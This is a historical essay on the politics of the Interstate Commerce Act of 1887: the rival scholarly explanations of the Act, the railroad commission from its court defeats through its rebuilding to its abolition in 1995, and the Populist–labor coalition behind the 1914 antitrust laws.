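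This clever account explains why Middle Atlantic members warmed to the bill between July and January, but there is little direct evidence that anyone did this on purpose. James concedes that nobody has yet shown that the merchants among the Mugwumps were the ones who campaigned for railroad laws. He also says that a party effect in January would have to come from what the negotiators and party leaders did, since the House held no earlier votes on the compromise itself. But there was one procedural vote, on January 17, when the House refused by 137 to 113 to take up the agreement. Of the members from the former Confederacy, 97 percent voted to take it up, while three-quarters of Midwestern members voted against. The House passed the agreement easily four days later. Members may only have wanted to finish other business first, but the refusal doesn't look like the work of a Democratic leadership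 hurrying to please New York.

A simpler explanation for the commission is also available: Republicans controlled the Senate, which had passed Cullom's bill almost unanimously, and House Democrats could get no law without the Senate's agreement. Poole and Rosenthal found that senators divided by party on railroad questions much more strictly than House members did, and suggest that a party with a narrow majority can't risk defections. James's theory is still needed to explain why the Democrats wanted a law that year, when they could have blamed the Senate and campaigned on the issue.

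The text of the Act therefore came from more than one source. Sanders's account explains the pooling ban and the wide reach of the short-haul rule, which came from Reagan's bill and the farming regions behind it. The commission came from the Senate, and James's account helps explain it. Kolko's account fits the text least well. Even the Senate bill, which was friendlier to the railroads, did not legalize pools, and James points out that this is very strange if the railroads controlled the committee that wrote it. The business historian Albro Martin made the same point at greater length in the 1970s. He agreed with the managers that legal pools were the sensible answer, and blamed Congress for giving in to popular prejudice. If Martin is right, Kolko correctly identified what the railroads wanted but was wrong to suppose that they got it.

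### Who came out ahead

Harbeson's 1967 reply to Kolko, subtitled *Conspiracy or Public Interest?*, argued for public interest. His argument bears more on what regulation did than on who lobbied for it. Railroads might welcome a law that also protected their customers, for example if both sides were tired of rates that changed every week. In that case, letters from executives who were happy with the law wouldn't prove a conspiracy.

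Historians mostly agree that short-haul rates fell after the Act and long-haul rates rose a little. Writers who thought the commission protected shippers pointed to the fall, and those who thought it propped up the railroads' cartels pointed to the rise. Long-haul rates might also have risen because business was good.

Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, argued that the short-haul rule could have done both by itself. Recall the invented railroad that has Millbrook to itself but competes with two other lines for the wheat of Railton. Suppose all the lines are charging $45 a car in both towns, and one thinks about cutting its Railton rate by $5 to steal customers. Without the rule, the cut costs it $5 on each Railton car. With the rule, it must also charge Millbrook $5 less, which costs it a further $5,000 a year on Millbrook's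 1,000 cars. Each line with captive towns has a new reason not to start a rate war, and none of them needs to agree to anything. (If competition is so fierce that no line thinks it can affect the Railton price, this doesn't work, and only the Millbrook rate changes.)

Whether the railroads gained overall depends on how much they made at Railton and lost at Millbrook, which we can't work out from theory. So Gilligan and colleagues looked at share prices. If investors expect a law to raise a company's profits, its shares should go up when the law becomes likely, before the profits arrive. The researchers used monthly returns from 1884 to 1888 for five groups of railroads and one group of coal companies, which were large short-haul shippers. After allowing for movements in the wider stock market, prices and business activity, they looked for unusual gains around two events, the Wabash decision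 in late 1886 and the commission's start in the spring of 1887.

Over the two events, coal shares gained 15.8 percent more than expected. Southern railroads gained 13.1 percent more and the big lines between Chicago and the East 11 percent more. The other three groups gained between 2 and 5 percent more, too little to rule out chance. Railroads did better where they had been earning high returns, which the economists took as a sign that they served captive towns like Millbrook. They did worse where farmland was valuable and farmers probably had more influence over state regulators.

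These results support Kolko only in part. If the Act had worked by propping up failed cartels, the railroads whose pools kept collapsing should have gained the most, but there was no sign that they did. The Southern railroads, which had the only pool that worked, gained more than any others.

One problem with the test is that the Wabash decision not only made a federal law more likely but also struck down state regulation of interstate rates, which was good for railroads whether or not Congress acted. Most of the Southern gain came in those two months. In a revised version published in 1990, the economists also reported that the commission's early interpretations of the short-haul rule had reversed some of the railroads' gains, contrary to what their theory predicted.

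Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, found stronger support for Kolko. Railroad shares rose significantly because of the Act, and they fell in the 1890s when the courts reduced the commission's powers. The second finding is more interesting. Investors might have welcomed the Act in 1887 simply because it was milder than Reagan's bill, but by the 1890s that bill was no longer a threat. If shares fell when the commission got weaker, some railroad investors must have thought that a working commission was good for them.

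Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, used share prices to study twenty major changes in regulation since 1887 and found that the method had surprisingly little power to detect their effects, because investors had usually seen the changes coming. A failure to find an effect would therefore be weak evidence that there was none. Prager did find one, so the criticism doesn't refute her result, but it does make the size of the gain and the choice of dates hard to trust.

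The method also misses farmers, the people Sanders cares about most. Farms had no traded shares, so the coal companies have to stand in for every short-haul shipper. The fall in short-haul rates suggests that many farmers gained too. Still, Kolko's account does best on the question of who gained, because the railroads lost the fight over pools but probably ended up better off anyway, at least for as long as the commission could enforce its rulings.

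## The railroad commission after 1887: defeat in court, rebuilding and abolition

President Cleveland chose mostly lawyers for the new commission. Its chairman, Thomas Cooley, had been chief justice of Michigan and had written a famous treatise on the constitutional limits of legislative power, which lawyers for business liked to cite. When Cleveland picked him, Cooley was running part of the bankrupt Wabash railroad for a federal court. Reagan's supporters had feared that the commissioners would share the railroads' views, and Cooley's background suggested he might.

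### The commission under Cooley

Cooley's commission worked much like a court. It usually declined to give general advice about what the Act meant and waited for someone to complain. Then it heard lawyers and witnesses and published a reasoned opinion.

In June 1887, in a case about the Louisville and Nashville Railroad, the commissioners answered the question Cullom had avoided in the Senate. A railroad could decide for itself that competition made a long trip different from a short one, but would face penalties if it was wrong. Competition from ships or from railroads outside the Act, such as Canadian lines, counted. Competition between two American railroads counted only in "rare and peculiar cases". In the invented example, the lines competing for Railton's wheat were ordinary American railroads, so the railroad could not normally have charged Millbrook more. The ruling gave farm towns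 a good part of what Reagan had wanted. It may also explain why Gilligan and colleagues found that the commission's early rulings took back some of the railroads' gains.

The commissioners were more careful about rates. In July 1887 they wrote that they had no general power to set them. They did claim that if a shipper complained and they found a rate unreasonable, they could name the highest reasonable rate. Gordon writes in the encyclopedia article *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway* that the commission worked on that assumption for a decade.

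The commission had trouble enforcing its orders. Judges could hear new evidence in enforcement cases, so railroads learned to hold theirs back until they were in court, which made the commission seem to have decided the case badly. In 1892 the Supreme Court also allowed a Chicago grain dealer to refuse to tell a grand jury whether he had taken rebates. Congress responded with a law that compelled such testimony in exchange for immunity, but the Court did not uphold it until 1896.

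### The decisions of 1896 and 1897

The first of the damaging rate cases began in October 1889, when the James and Mayer Buggy Company of Cincinnati complained about the cost of shipping to Georgia. The commission cut the rate to Atlanta from $1.07 to $1 per hundred pounds, but in 1896 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to enforce the cut. The lower courts had found the old rate reasonable, and the justices added that they found nothing in the Act that gave the commission power to fix rates.

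The commission's lawyers challenged that remark the next year, in the case that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company*. Business associations in Cincinnati and Chicago had complained that the railroads were keeping their members out of Southern markets. First-class freight cost 76 cents per hundred pounds for the 290 miles from Cincinnati to Knoxville. From New York, 763 miles away by the railroads' own count, it cost a dollar. The commission's lawyer blamed the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, the one pool that Kolko thought had worked. He said its members had divided the country into territories and charged prohibitive rates on freight that crossed the line.

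In May 1894 the commission ordered railroads to charge no more than 53 cents from Cincinnati to Knoxville, and it set similar limits for six classes of freight to eight Southern cities. The railroads did not comply. Before the Supreme Court, the commission's lawyer George Edmunds, who had been a senator when Congress passed the Act, argued that ordering a railroad to be reasonable without saying what was reasonable would be only "a moral lecture".

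Justice David Brewer rejected this. He wrote that deciding whether a past rate was reasonable was a judge's job, but setting a future rate was a legislature's. He reasoned that Congress would not grant such a large power by implication when it could do so plainly, and he quoted the laws of eleven states that explicitly told their commissions to make or revise rates. The Act also let a railroad change its rates after giving notice, which made no sense if the commission could fix them. Brewer added that a commission with this power could set every interstate rate in the country with one order. He also cited the commissioners' own disclaimer of July 1887 against them.

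This was a reasonable reading of the text. In practice, though, if the commission found that 76 cents was too much, the railroad could now charge 75, and the merchants would have to bring a new complaint.

In November 1897 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the short-haul clause in *ICC v. Alabama Midland Railway Co*. Cotton from Montgomery, Alabama, passed through the smaller town of Troy on its way to the Atlantic ports. The railroads charged 40 cents per hundred pounds from Montgomery and 47 cents from Troy, although Troy was closer. The Court held that competition between rival routes could make the two trips "substantially" different, and that federal judges could review the commission's findings on whether it had. The Court also said that competition would not excuse every higher charge, but a railroad could now usually charge Millbrook $45 again without asking permission. Troy's board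 of trade lost the case more than five years after filing its complaint in June 1892.

Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, writing that these decisions left the commission without "authority to do anything of an effective character". Gordon notes that the commission won only one appeal in the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906. The commission still existed, but it had failed the other two tests within eleven years of its creation.

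Few of the people who had made the Act were able to repair it. Reagan had left the Senate in 1891 to chair a new railroad commission in Texas, which, unlike the federal commission, had the power to set rates. Cullom introduced a bill to restore the federal commission's powers, but it did not pass. The complaints behind these cases had come from a buggy company, merchants in two cities and a town board of trade. Farmers had supplied many of the votes for the law, but organized businesses were better able to spend five years in court.

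Meanwhile, the railroads merged, as Charles Francis Adams had predicted. By 1906 about seven groups of owners controlled roughly two-thirds of the country's track.

### Skowronek's explanation and his critics

Skowronek thinks that so much pressure for a law produced such a weak agency partly because judges and party politicians had good reasons not to share the work of governing. Industrial growth, conflict between workers and employers, and a larger role in world affairs all created work for a national government. European governments had permanent bureaucracies to take it on, while in the United States judges and party politicians did such work. Party leaders used government posts to reward supporters, and a professional civil service would have taken those posts away. Judges already decided what a railroad could lawfully charge.

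From 1877 to 1900, therefore, reformers got what Skowronek calls patchwork. Politicians added something new where the pressure was greatest but left the old institutions in charge. The same happened in the army. By 1877 American officers were studying Prussia's reforms and asking for a trained professional core that could expand in wartime, but even the war with Spain in 1898 brought only stopgap measures. Skowronek argues that if demand alone produced agencies, the country would have had many more of them much earlier.

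He calls the period after 1900 reconstitution. The elections of the 1890s had given the Republicans secure control of Washington, so presidents could build agencies with less political risk. Once that control weakened, Congress and the president fought over who should direct the agencies. The government gained substantial administrative power, but several authorities competed to control it.

Skowronek's account only partly fits the 1897 decision. The judges did strip the Act of its force, as he says, but Brewer's opinion did not rest on a shortage of staff or skill. The commission had investigated the rates, heard both sides and worked out a detailed schedule. It lacked a sentence in the Act authorizing it to set rates, which Georgia and Illinois had written into the laws for their own commissions. Skowronek could reply that Congress omitted the sentence because its members wanted to pass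 a hard quarrel to someone else, as politicians in a state of courts and parties would.

Other historians think Skowronek underrates what came before. *Ruling Passions* treats his book as one of two foundational works for historians of nineteenth-century policy, and links both to the field's reluctance to trace that century's policies back to the founding. Richard John's *Farewell to the Party Period* disputes the idea that few institutions other than courts and parties had much influence on American life. The Post Office reached almost every town, and federal officials surveyed and sold land across the continent. Brian Balogh, like Mashaw, has made a similar case about the early federal government. These criticisms weaken Skowronek's starting point more than his argument about railroads, since delivering mail and selling land did not require an official to tell a private company what to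 charge.

Hiroshi Okayama instead attributes the commission's troubles to its sponsors' decision to make it look like a court. In the debates of 1884 and 1885, critics objected that only judges could settle disputes over private rights. The commission's supporters had started from the example of the state railroad commissions, and they responded by making theirs more judicial. The Act even provided for commissioners' salaries to be paid in the same manner as those of federal judges. Presidents then appointed lawyers, and judges reviewed the commission's decisions as though they came from a lower court. Okayama thinks the commission matters more than recent scholars have allowed, because later agencies copied its hearings and case-by-case method. His explanation of its troubles fits the evidence of the 1890s better than the idea of an undeveloped state does, since the court-like form that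 helped get the commission through Congress also encouraged judges to retry its cases.

In *The Novice Administrative State*, Glock (2023) argues that lawyers and politicians wanted commissions mainly to replace juries, which were unpredictable. A commission that heard the same kind of dispute for years would learn the subject and give businesses more consistent answers. Nobody expected new members to be experts. Glock examined every appointment to five federal commissions between 1887 and 1935 and found that presidents cared most about balancing parties and regions, at least until the late 1920s. Of the five men who signed the 1894 rate order, two had been congressmen and one a judge.

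### Rebuilding the commission, 1903 to 1910

The railroads themselves wanted the first of the new laws. By 1900 the largest shippers could force a railroad to give them rebates by threatening to send their freight elsewhere, and a law against rebates would let every railroad refuse. Lawyers for the Pennsylvania Railroad helped write the Elkins Act of 1903, which made any departure from the published rate an offense and punished both the railroad that gave a rebate and the shipper who took it. It also removed prison as a penalty, leaving fines of up to $20,000 for each offense. Shippers who had never received a rebate liked the act too, and almost nobody in Congress opposed it. In 1907 a federal judge used it to fine Standard Oil $29 million, though an appeals court threw out the fine the next year.

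The strongest evidence for Kolko's argument is that the Act gave the commission no power over the level of rates, although most shippers were asking for it.

The demand for rate-setting power came from elsewhere. The Democrats had called for a stronger commission in their 1896 platform. Edward Bacon, a Milwaukee grain merchant, organized business associations across the country to support the idea, and the commissioners asked Congress for the power year after year. Theodore Roosevelt took up the cause after winning the 1904 election. He wanted the commission's rate to take effect at once and stay in force unless a court reversed it. Some railroad presidents, including Alexander Cassatt of the Pennsylvania, could accept this, but many could not, and Samuel Spencer of the Southern Railway led a national publicity campaign against it.

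The Hepburn Act passed in 1906 by 346 votes to 7 in the House and 71 to 3 in the Senate, despite a long fight over how far courts could review the commission's decisions. Conservative senators wanted judges to be able to reconsider everything the commission did, while Roosevelt's side wanted them to check only that it had stayed within its powers. The final text let railroads sue but left the scope of review undefined, so senators on both sides could vote for it, much as their predecessors had voted for the phrase "substantially similar circumstances".

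This time the unclear wording helped the commission. The Act let it set a maximum rate after a complaint, and the order took effect unless the railroad sued and persuaded a court to stop it. A railroad that disobeyed faced a fine of $5,000 a day. Before 1906 the commission had been the one that had to sue, and delay had helped the railroad. The Supreme Court had also changed its attitude, and by 1912 it was holding that judges should not reweigh the evidence if the commission had substantial grounds for its decision. *The Troubled Subject of Railroad Regulation in the Progressive Era* (Harrison, 2009) describes federal rate-making by an independent commission as the characteristic solution of the period.

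The third law, the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910, began as President William Howard Taft's bill, but he lost control of it. Taft wanted a special Commerce Court to hear appeals from the commission, and he wanted to let railroads agree on rates among themselves under supervision. Midwestern Republicans who had turned against him joined with Democrats to strike out the rate agreements. They also removed the words "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions" from the short-haul clause, so a railroad had to ask the commission before charging more for a shorter trip than a longer one. This closed the gap that the Troy case had opened. The act also allowed the commission to suspend a rate increase while it investigated, and made the railroad prove that the increase was justified. The Commerce Court overruled the commission so often that Congress abolished the court in 1913, after the Senate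 had removed one of its judges for corruption.

The commission soon used its new powers. In 1910 the big railroads asked for a general rate increase. Louis Brandeis, appearing for eastern shippers, argued that the railroads could save a million dollars a day through scientific management, and in 1911 the commission refused the increase. In 1914 the Supreme Court upheld the new short-haul clause in a dispute over towns such as Reno and Spokane, which paid more for goods from the East than the Pacific ports beyond them. The same year the Court let the commission override the rates that Texas set for trips inside the state, because those rates kept merchants from Shreveport, Louisiana, out of East Texas. Texas had begun setting such rates under a state commission chaired by Reagan.

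Between 1906 and 1917 the commission passed all three tests, but its original coalition had little to do with it. Merchants, a Republican president and rebel Republicans had joined the farm-state Democrats. They benefited from an existing commission, which had a body of decisions, commissioners who could testify about what they could not do, and a statute that Congress only had to amend.

The commission's decisions may still have been unwise. Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that the commission held rates down while costs rose, and that the railroads could not raise the money to modernize. His criticism is serious, but it describes the opposite of a commission captured by the railroads.

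### The Transportation Act of 1920 and the 1920s

During the First World War the railroads serving New York harbor could not work together, and service there collapsed. Wilson put the nation's railroads under federal control at the end of 1917. When the war ended, Congress had to decide how to return them to their owners.

The railroad unions backed a plan for the government to buy the railroads and run them through a board representing workers, managers and the public. Investors wanted a guaranteed return, and shippers wanted the commission back in charge of rates. Commissioner Edgar Clark was probably the main author of the House bill, so the commission also had a say in the legislation (Revell 2000, *Cooperation, Capture, and Autonomy*).

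In the Transportation Act of 1920, Congress rejected public ownership and gave the commission more power than it had ever had. The commission could now set minimum as well as maximum rates, and it had a new duty to set them so that the railroads as a group could earn a fair return, at first up to 6 percent. It controlled the building of new lines, the closing of old ones and the sale of railroad shares. It also had to plan the merger of the country's railroads into a small number of systems. It could permit pools, which Platt had wanted when he refused to sign the 1887 agreement.

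Farm and labor groups disliked the result, and in 1924 many of them supported Robert La Follette for president on a platform that called for repeal. The farming side of the 1887 coalition was now trying to undo the commission's newest powers, while investors defended them.

The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that commissions go through a life cycle and grow passive with age, and that the railroad commission had come to identify with the railroads by the 1920s. Ari and Olive Hoogenboom, in their history of the commission, describe it as lethargic in that decade. A common explanation is that Republican presidents replaced its Progressive members with friends of business.

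Revell examined the commission's decisions on whether one railroad had to let another use its tracks and terminals, and found that they do not fit this explanation. In a 1922 case from York, Pennsylvania, the most pro-railroad opinion came from a Wilson appointee. In 1928, when the railroads supposedly controlled the commission, it made one railroad keep sharing twelve miles of its main line with a competitor. Revell thinks that the commission's own precedents and procedures protected it from direct pressure. The pressure it did face was often regional. Senators who disliked John Esch's votes on coal rates refused to confirm him for another term, although he had sponsored the 1920 Act in the House. The track-sharing cases show that the commission had not simply changed sides, but they are too narrow to show that it was tough on rates or mergers.

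### The charge of capture

The law was meant to protect shippers from a railroad monopoly, but the railroads were now losing freight to trucks. In 1935 Congress put interstate trucking under the commission, at the urging of the railroads, state regulators and the commission itself. Farmers won an exemption for trucks carrying farm produce, a concession that removed the most likely opponents. The commission decided who could enter the trucking business and on which routes. In 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto to let carriers set rates together without breaking the antitrust laws.

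Four years later the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *The Marasmus of the ICC* (marasmus is a medical term for wasting away) that an agency needs political supporters to survive, and that this one had changed supporters. Farmers, shippers and reforming presidents had sustained it until about 1920. After that it relied on the railroads, which praised it and defended its independence. In return it allowed them higher rates, protected them from trucks and barges, and tolerated their agreements. Huntington concluded that the commission's independence had lost its purpose. Congress had meant it to ensure impartiality, but it now cut the commission off from everyone except the railroads.

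His account explains why the commission lasted so long, but if the railroads had captured it, they should have done better than they did. They declined over the following decades, and the largest, the Penn Central, went bankrupt in 1970. The commission made companies keep running lines that lost money. It took about ten years to decide on a merger for the Rock Island railroad, which went bankrupt soon afterward. In 1961 the Southern Railway bought large new grain cars and tried to cut its rates by about 60 percent. Barge operators, truckers and some grain businesses objected, and the fight lasted until 1965.

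In that case the commission was restricting competition rather than prices, which hurt the railroad. It had come to protect every carrier's existing share of traffic and the shippers who had built their businesses around existing rates. Truckers, who could keep newcomers out, probably gained the most. By the test of use, the commission was failing long before 1980. It still issued thousands of orders, but many protected one regulated firm from another.

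### Deregulation and abolition

Another mixed coalition dismantled the system. The campaign to deregulate trucking in the late 1970s brought together Senator Edward Kennedy, President Carter, free-market economists, Ralph Nader's consumer advocates and the National Association of Manufacturers. Nader's group thought the commission served business, while the manufacturers thought it hindered it. The trucking companies and the Teamsters union fought to keep their regulator, which is strong evidence that it had benefited them. Carter's appointees to the commission began relaxing the rules before Congress acted.

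The railroads, by contrast, wanted to be free of regulation. The Staggers Act of 1980 let them set most of their own rates and sign confidential contracts with individual customers, so large shippers could again get the kind of private discount that Congress had banned in 1887. Coal-burning electric utilities and other customers that depended on a single railroad worried about what they would pay. Congress kept some protection for them by letting the commission review a rate if the customer had no real alternative and the charge was well above the railroad's costs.

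After 1980 the commission had few powers, and neither the railroads nor the reformers had much reason to save it. Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and were looking for agencies to close, and President Clinton signed the law abolishing the commission in December 1995. Its remaining duties, mainly railroad mergers and complaints from shippers served by only one railroad, went to a small new agency, the Surface Transportation Board. An Iowa farmer with the same grievance as in 1886 could in principle still take it to the Board, but a full rate case can cost the shipper millions of dollars, and grain shippers have hardly ever brought one.

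## Farmers and unions: the Populist defeat of 1896 and the antitrust laws of 1914

While the Supreme Court was stripping the railroad commission of much of its power in the 1890s, many of the farmers who had wanted a railroad law were trying to build a national party with industrial workers. Most of the workers stayed away, and the party barely survived the election of 1896. But in 1914, a Congress led by farm-state Democrats passed two antitrust laws with the unions' support.

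### The platforms of 1889 and 1892

The Southern Farmers' Alliance began in Texas, where its members bought supplies and sold cotton together, and by the late 1880s it was one of the largest farmers' organizations in the country. Prices had been falling for two decades, so a farmer with a mortgage had to grow more each year to pay it. The Alliance wanted the government to put more money into circulation, lend to farmers against stored crops and take over the railroads.

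The Knights of Labor admitted almost anyone who worked, including women, Black workers and the unskilled. Many of their leaders blamed hard times on a shortage of money, and six of the eight bills their lobbyists supported in 1886 were about land. In December 1889 the Knights met the Alliance in St. Louis and endorsed its demands, none of which dealt with wages, hours or strikes. The Knights were also shrinking. They had about 700,000 members at their peak in 1886, and within a year they had lost 176,000 in nine northeastern cities.

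Skilled workers were moving to the American Federation of Labor (AFL), a group of craft unions such as the cigar makers and carpenters. Its president, Samuel Gompers, wanted higher pay and shorter hours, which he expected to win from employers through strikes and contracts. His main demand of the government was that judges leave unions alone. He refused to work with the Farmers' Alliance, and in 1892 he described the new farmers' party as one "mainly of employing farmers". He had a point, since a farmer who hired men for the harvest had little reason to want an eight-hour day.

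The Populist Party, officially the People's Party, took most of its 1892 platform from earlier Alliance statements. In the preamble, delegates complained that "urban workmen are denied the right to organize for self-protection", but their main demands were for silver money, an income tax, land for settlers, and public ownership of railroads and telegraphs. They put the workers' demands in a separate list of resolutions, which they explicitly left out of the platform. In that list they supported shorter hours, asked for limits on immigration, and called for the abolition of the Pinkertons, the private guards whom employers hired during strikes. They also urged a boycott of clothing manufacturers in Rochester, New York, who were fighting the Knights.

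Two days later, Pinkerton guards fought a gun battle with steelworkers at Homestead, Pennsylvania. Even so, the Populist Party's candidate, James Weaver of Iowa, won only 8.5 percent of the national vote that November. The four states he carried, Kansas, Colorado, Idaho and Nevada, had few factories.

A local attempt in Illinois got further. In 1894, during a severe depression, Populist farmers negotiated with Chicago unionists and socialists over an eleven-point program. The farmers accepted ten points but refused to endorse collective ownership of all industry. Henry Demarest Lloyd, a wealthy journalist, proposed instead that candidates support collective ownership of whatever the people "elect to operate for the commonwealth". Both sides accepted this wording, which farmers took to mean that voters would decide each case and socialists took as a promise of socialism. Their ticket did badly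 that fall.

### Why so many workers voted for McKinley

In 1896 the Democrats rejected their own president, Grover Cleveland, and nominated William Jennings Bryan of Nebraska on a platform of free silver. The Populists could split the vote with their own candidate or support Bryan. They nominated Bryan but chose their own vice-presidential candidate, Tom Watson of Georgia, because many Southern Populists hated the Democrats they had been fighting at home. The Republican, William McKinley, won with 51 percent of the vote and carried every state in the Northeast and around the Great Lakes.

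The silver plan offered workers very little. The mint would have turned anyone's silver into dollars at the old rate of sixteen ounces of silver to one of gold. On the open market an ounce of gold cost about thirty ounces of silver, so miners and dealers would have rushed their silver to the mint, and prices would have gone up. To use invented figures, suppose a Kansas farmer owes $1,000 and sells his wheat for 50 cents a bushel. He needs 2,000 bushels to clear the debt, but only about 1,333 if prices rise by half. A Pittsburgh millworker who earns $10 a week and spends $5 of it on food would then pay $7.50 for the same food, and would be poorer until he got a raise.

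Tariffs also divided farmers and workers. Cotton and wheat farmers sold at world prices but paid more for manufactured goods because of import duties. Many factory workers believed that the same duties protected their jobs, and in 1888 the Republicans had sent labor leaders around the country to tell them so. The Knights avoided party politics partly because their members disagreed about the tariff. Terence Powderly, who had led the Knights when they endorsed the Alliance's program, campaigned for McKinley in 1896. Many workers also blamed the Democrats for the depression, which had begun under Cleveland.

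Coal miners should have been the easiest workers to win over. They often lived among farmers, their union took in unskilled men, and some of its leaders had backed the Populists. But only three of the ten Ohio counties with the highest proportion of strikers in 1893 and 1894 voted for Bryan, and only one of the ten in Illinois did. All four had voted Democratic in 1892, so Bryan gained no new counties for the Democrats in either group. Historians disagree about how union members voted, which county returns can't show.

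Race divided the coalition most in the South. Some Populists there sought Black votes, and Democrats responded with fraud, violence and appeals to white supremacy. *Agrarian Politics and Parties after 1896*, a chapter of Sanders's *Roots of Reform*, describes the poll taxes and literacy tests that Southern states then adopted. These kept poor white farmers as well as Black citizens from voting. Most Populists opposed the restrictions, but some accepted them in the hope that white Southerners could then divide over economics. In the North, many craft unions excluded Black workers and looked down on recent immigrants. The Populists' demand for limits on immigration might have pleased those unions, but it offered nothing to the immigrants who did much of the factory work.

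Gompers thought a union would split if it committed itself to a party, much as unions today split over data centers. In 1894 his opponents in the AFL replaced him with a mine workers' leader who had supported the Populists, but Gompers was back within a year. His caution did not decide the 1896 election. Fewer than 4 percent of workers outside farming belonged to unions, so Bryan would have lost even if every union member had voted for him.

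### Back through the Democratic Party

Sanders argues that farm-led reform survived in Congress after 1896, contrary to the usual account that it died that year. Her four reasons are that farmers formed new organizations, direct primaries weakened party bosses, Bryan remained the most influential Democrat, and the farming regions still had the same quarrel with industry and finance.

Bryan kept trying to win over workers. His 1900 platform condemned court orders against strikers and the blacklisting of union members, and proposed a federal labor bureau. He lost again, and six western states he had carried in 1896 went to the Republicans. In 1908 he took several planks from the AFL and lost a third time. But the conservatives in his party had done even worse with their own candidate in 1904, and in 1912 Woodrow Wilson needed Bryan's followers to win the nomination. According to Sanders, Bryan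 wrote the platform Wilson ran on.

Meanwhile, the courts had driven the AFL into politics. Judges could issue injunctions ordering workers to stop a strike or picket, and could jail, without a jury trial, anyone who disobeyed. Employers also used the Sherman Act of 1890, which banned every "combination" or conspiracy in restraint of trade. In 1908 the Supreme Court applied it to a hatters' union that had organized a boycott of a nonunion manufacturer in Danbury, Connecticut. The manufacturer eventually won about $250,000, and the members' own savings and homes were at risk.

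Farm-state Democrats took up the unions' cause. In 1910 the House voted on whether to bar the Justice Department from spending money on antitrust cases against unions. Gerald Friedman, reviewing Sanders, notes that 98 percent of Democrats supported the ban and 74 percent of Republicans opposed it. But according to the Independent Institute's review of her book, Sanders found that farmers adopted labor's legislative program and got very weak support for their own in return.

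### The laws of 1914

The Sherman Act did not define restraint of trade, which annoyed people on opposite sides. Farm-state members of Congress thought judges had too much room to excuse big companies, and wanted the law to list the forbidden practices. Many businessmen wanted to know whether a deal was legal before they signed it.

Wilson had also promised farm-state Democrats that an antitrust bill would ban interlocking directorates, in which the same men sat on the boards of competing companies. In 1913 two Texas congressmen, Robert Henry and Joe Eagle, had tried to add the ban to his banking bill. Kolko's *The Triumph of Conservatism* recounts how Wilson defeated them by making that promise and getting Bryan to endorse the banking bill.

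Henry Clayton of Alabama, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, produced the antitrust bill in April 1914. It covered practices such as cutting prices in one town to ruin a local competitor and selling goods on condition that the buyer not deal with a rival. The House passed it on June 5 by 277 votes to 54. Congress later removed most of the criminal penalties and limited several bans to cases that reduced competition. Senator James Reed of Missouri complained that the bill had gone from a raging lion to "a tabby cat with soft gums".

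A separate bill covered the Federal Trade Commission. The version that the House also passed on June 5 let the commission do little more than investigate companies and advise the Attorney General. George Rublee, a lawyer who had belonged to Theodore Roosevelt's Progressive Party, had drafted a stronger proposal that banned "unfair methods of competition" and let the commission order companies to stop using them. He and Louis Brandeis, who advised Wilson on antitrust, took it to the president in early June. Wilson accepted it, and it became section 5 of the law he signed on September 26. He signed the Clayton Act on October 15.

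| Group | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Farm-state Democrats | A list of banned practices, with criminal penalties | A list of banned practices, with exceptions and few criminal penalties |
| Farmers' cooperatives | Freedom to sell crops jointly | Protection for nonprofit groups that issued no shares |
| Unions | Full exemption from the antitrust laws, and an end to injunctions against strikes and boycotts | Sections 6 and 20 of the Clayton Act |
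| Many business groups | A commission that could approve a plan in advance | A commission, but no stated power to approve plans |

### What the unions were promised

The April draft provided only that the antitrust laws did not forbid the "existence and operation" of unions. Union leaders objected because their members had been sued for what they did, not for having a union. But Wilson considered a complete exemption to be class legislation, meaning a privilege for one group, and several committee members failed to get one into the bill.

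Congress instead declared, in the final version of section 6, that human labor "is not a commodity or article of commerce". The section also said that unions and their members were not illegal conspiracies under the antitrust laws, and that members could "lawfully" carry out "legitimate" aims. In section 20, Congress told federal judges not to forbid strikes, peaceful persuasion and certain boycotts in disputes between "an employer and employees" over terms of employment. Gompers called the result labor's Magna Carta. According to Kolko, opponents of unions praised it too.

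Members of Congress had been warned about one of the main gaps, the secondary boycott. This is pressure on a third party, for example a threat to strike against a shop unless it stops buying from an employer in a dispute. During the House debate, Andrew Volstead, a Minnesota Republican, asked whether section 20 made it legal. Edwin Webb of North Carolina, the Democrat in charge of the bill, answered that "we did not intend, I will say frankly, to legalize the secondary boycott". Volstead offered an amendment on the point, and Webb said he would have voted for it if he had thought it necessary. The unions' allies got a text that labor leaders could celebrate, but Webb had said publicly that it did not cover one of labor's most effective tactics.

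### Kolko's 1914 and Sanders's 1914

Kolko argues that the trade commission gave big business what it had been requesting for years, and his evidence is better here than for the railroad law of 1887. In late 1913 the National Civic Federation, which had strong business ties, gave the Attorney General a draft bill for a seven-member commission. *Competition for Antitrust*, a recent paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, also treats the federation as crucial to the outcome. Wilson told Congress in January 1914 that "nothing hampers business like uncertainty". Rublee sat on the trust committee of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and business lawyers sent advice to Joseph Davies, who Kolko says did the most within the administration to shape the bill.

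But business was less united than Kolko's conclusion suggests. The Chamber's members voted only 307 to 306 in favor of having a commission rule on the legality of proposed actions. The National Association of Manufacturers took no position. Bankers opposed the ban on shared directors, which Kolko dismisses as unimportant. He also argues that businessmen often opposed reform as a tactic for winning concessions. That was sometimes true, but if opposition to a law can be explained as bargaining over it, hardly any evidence could count against him.

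Many business supporters cared most about the power to approve business plans in advance. Congress deliberately left it out, as Kolko accepts. A Congress that simply did what large firms asked would have put it in.

Sanders again relies on the votes. She classes districts as core or periphery by factory output per person in the surrounding trading area in 1919. On her reading, members from the periphery were the main supporters of the laws of this period, joined by some Midwesterners and a few Northern Democrats close to the unions. Republicans from the industrial core led the opposition.

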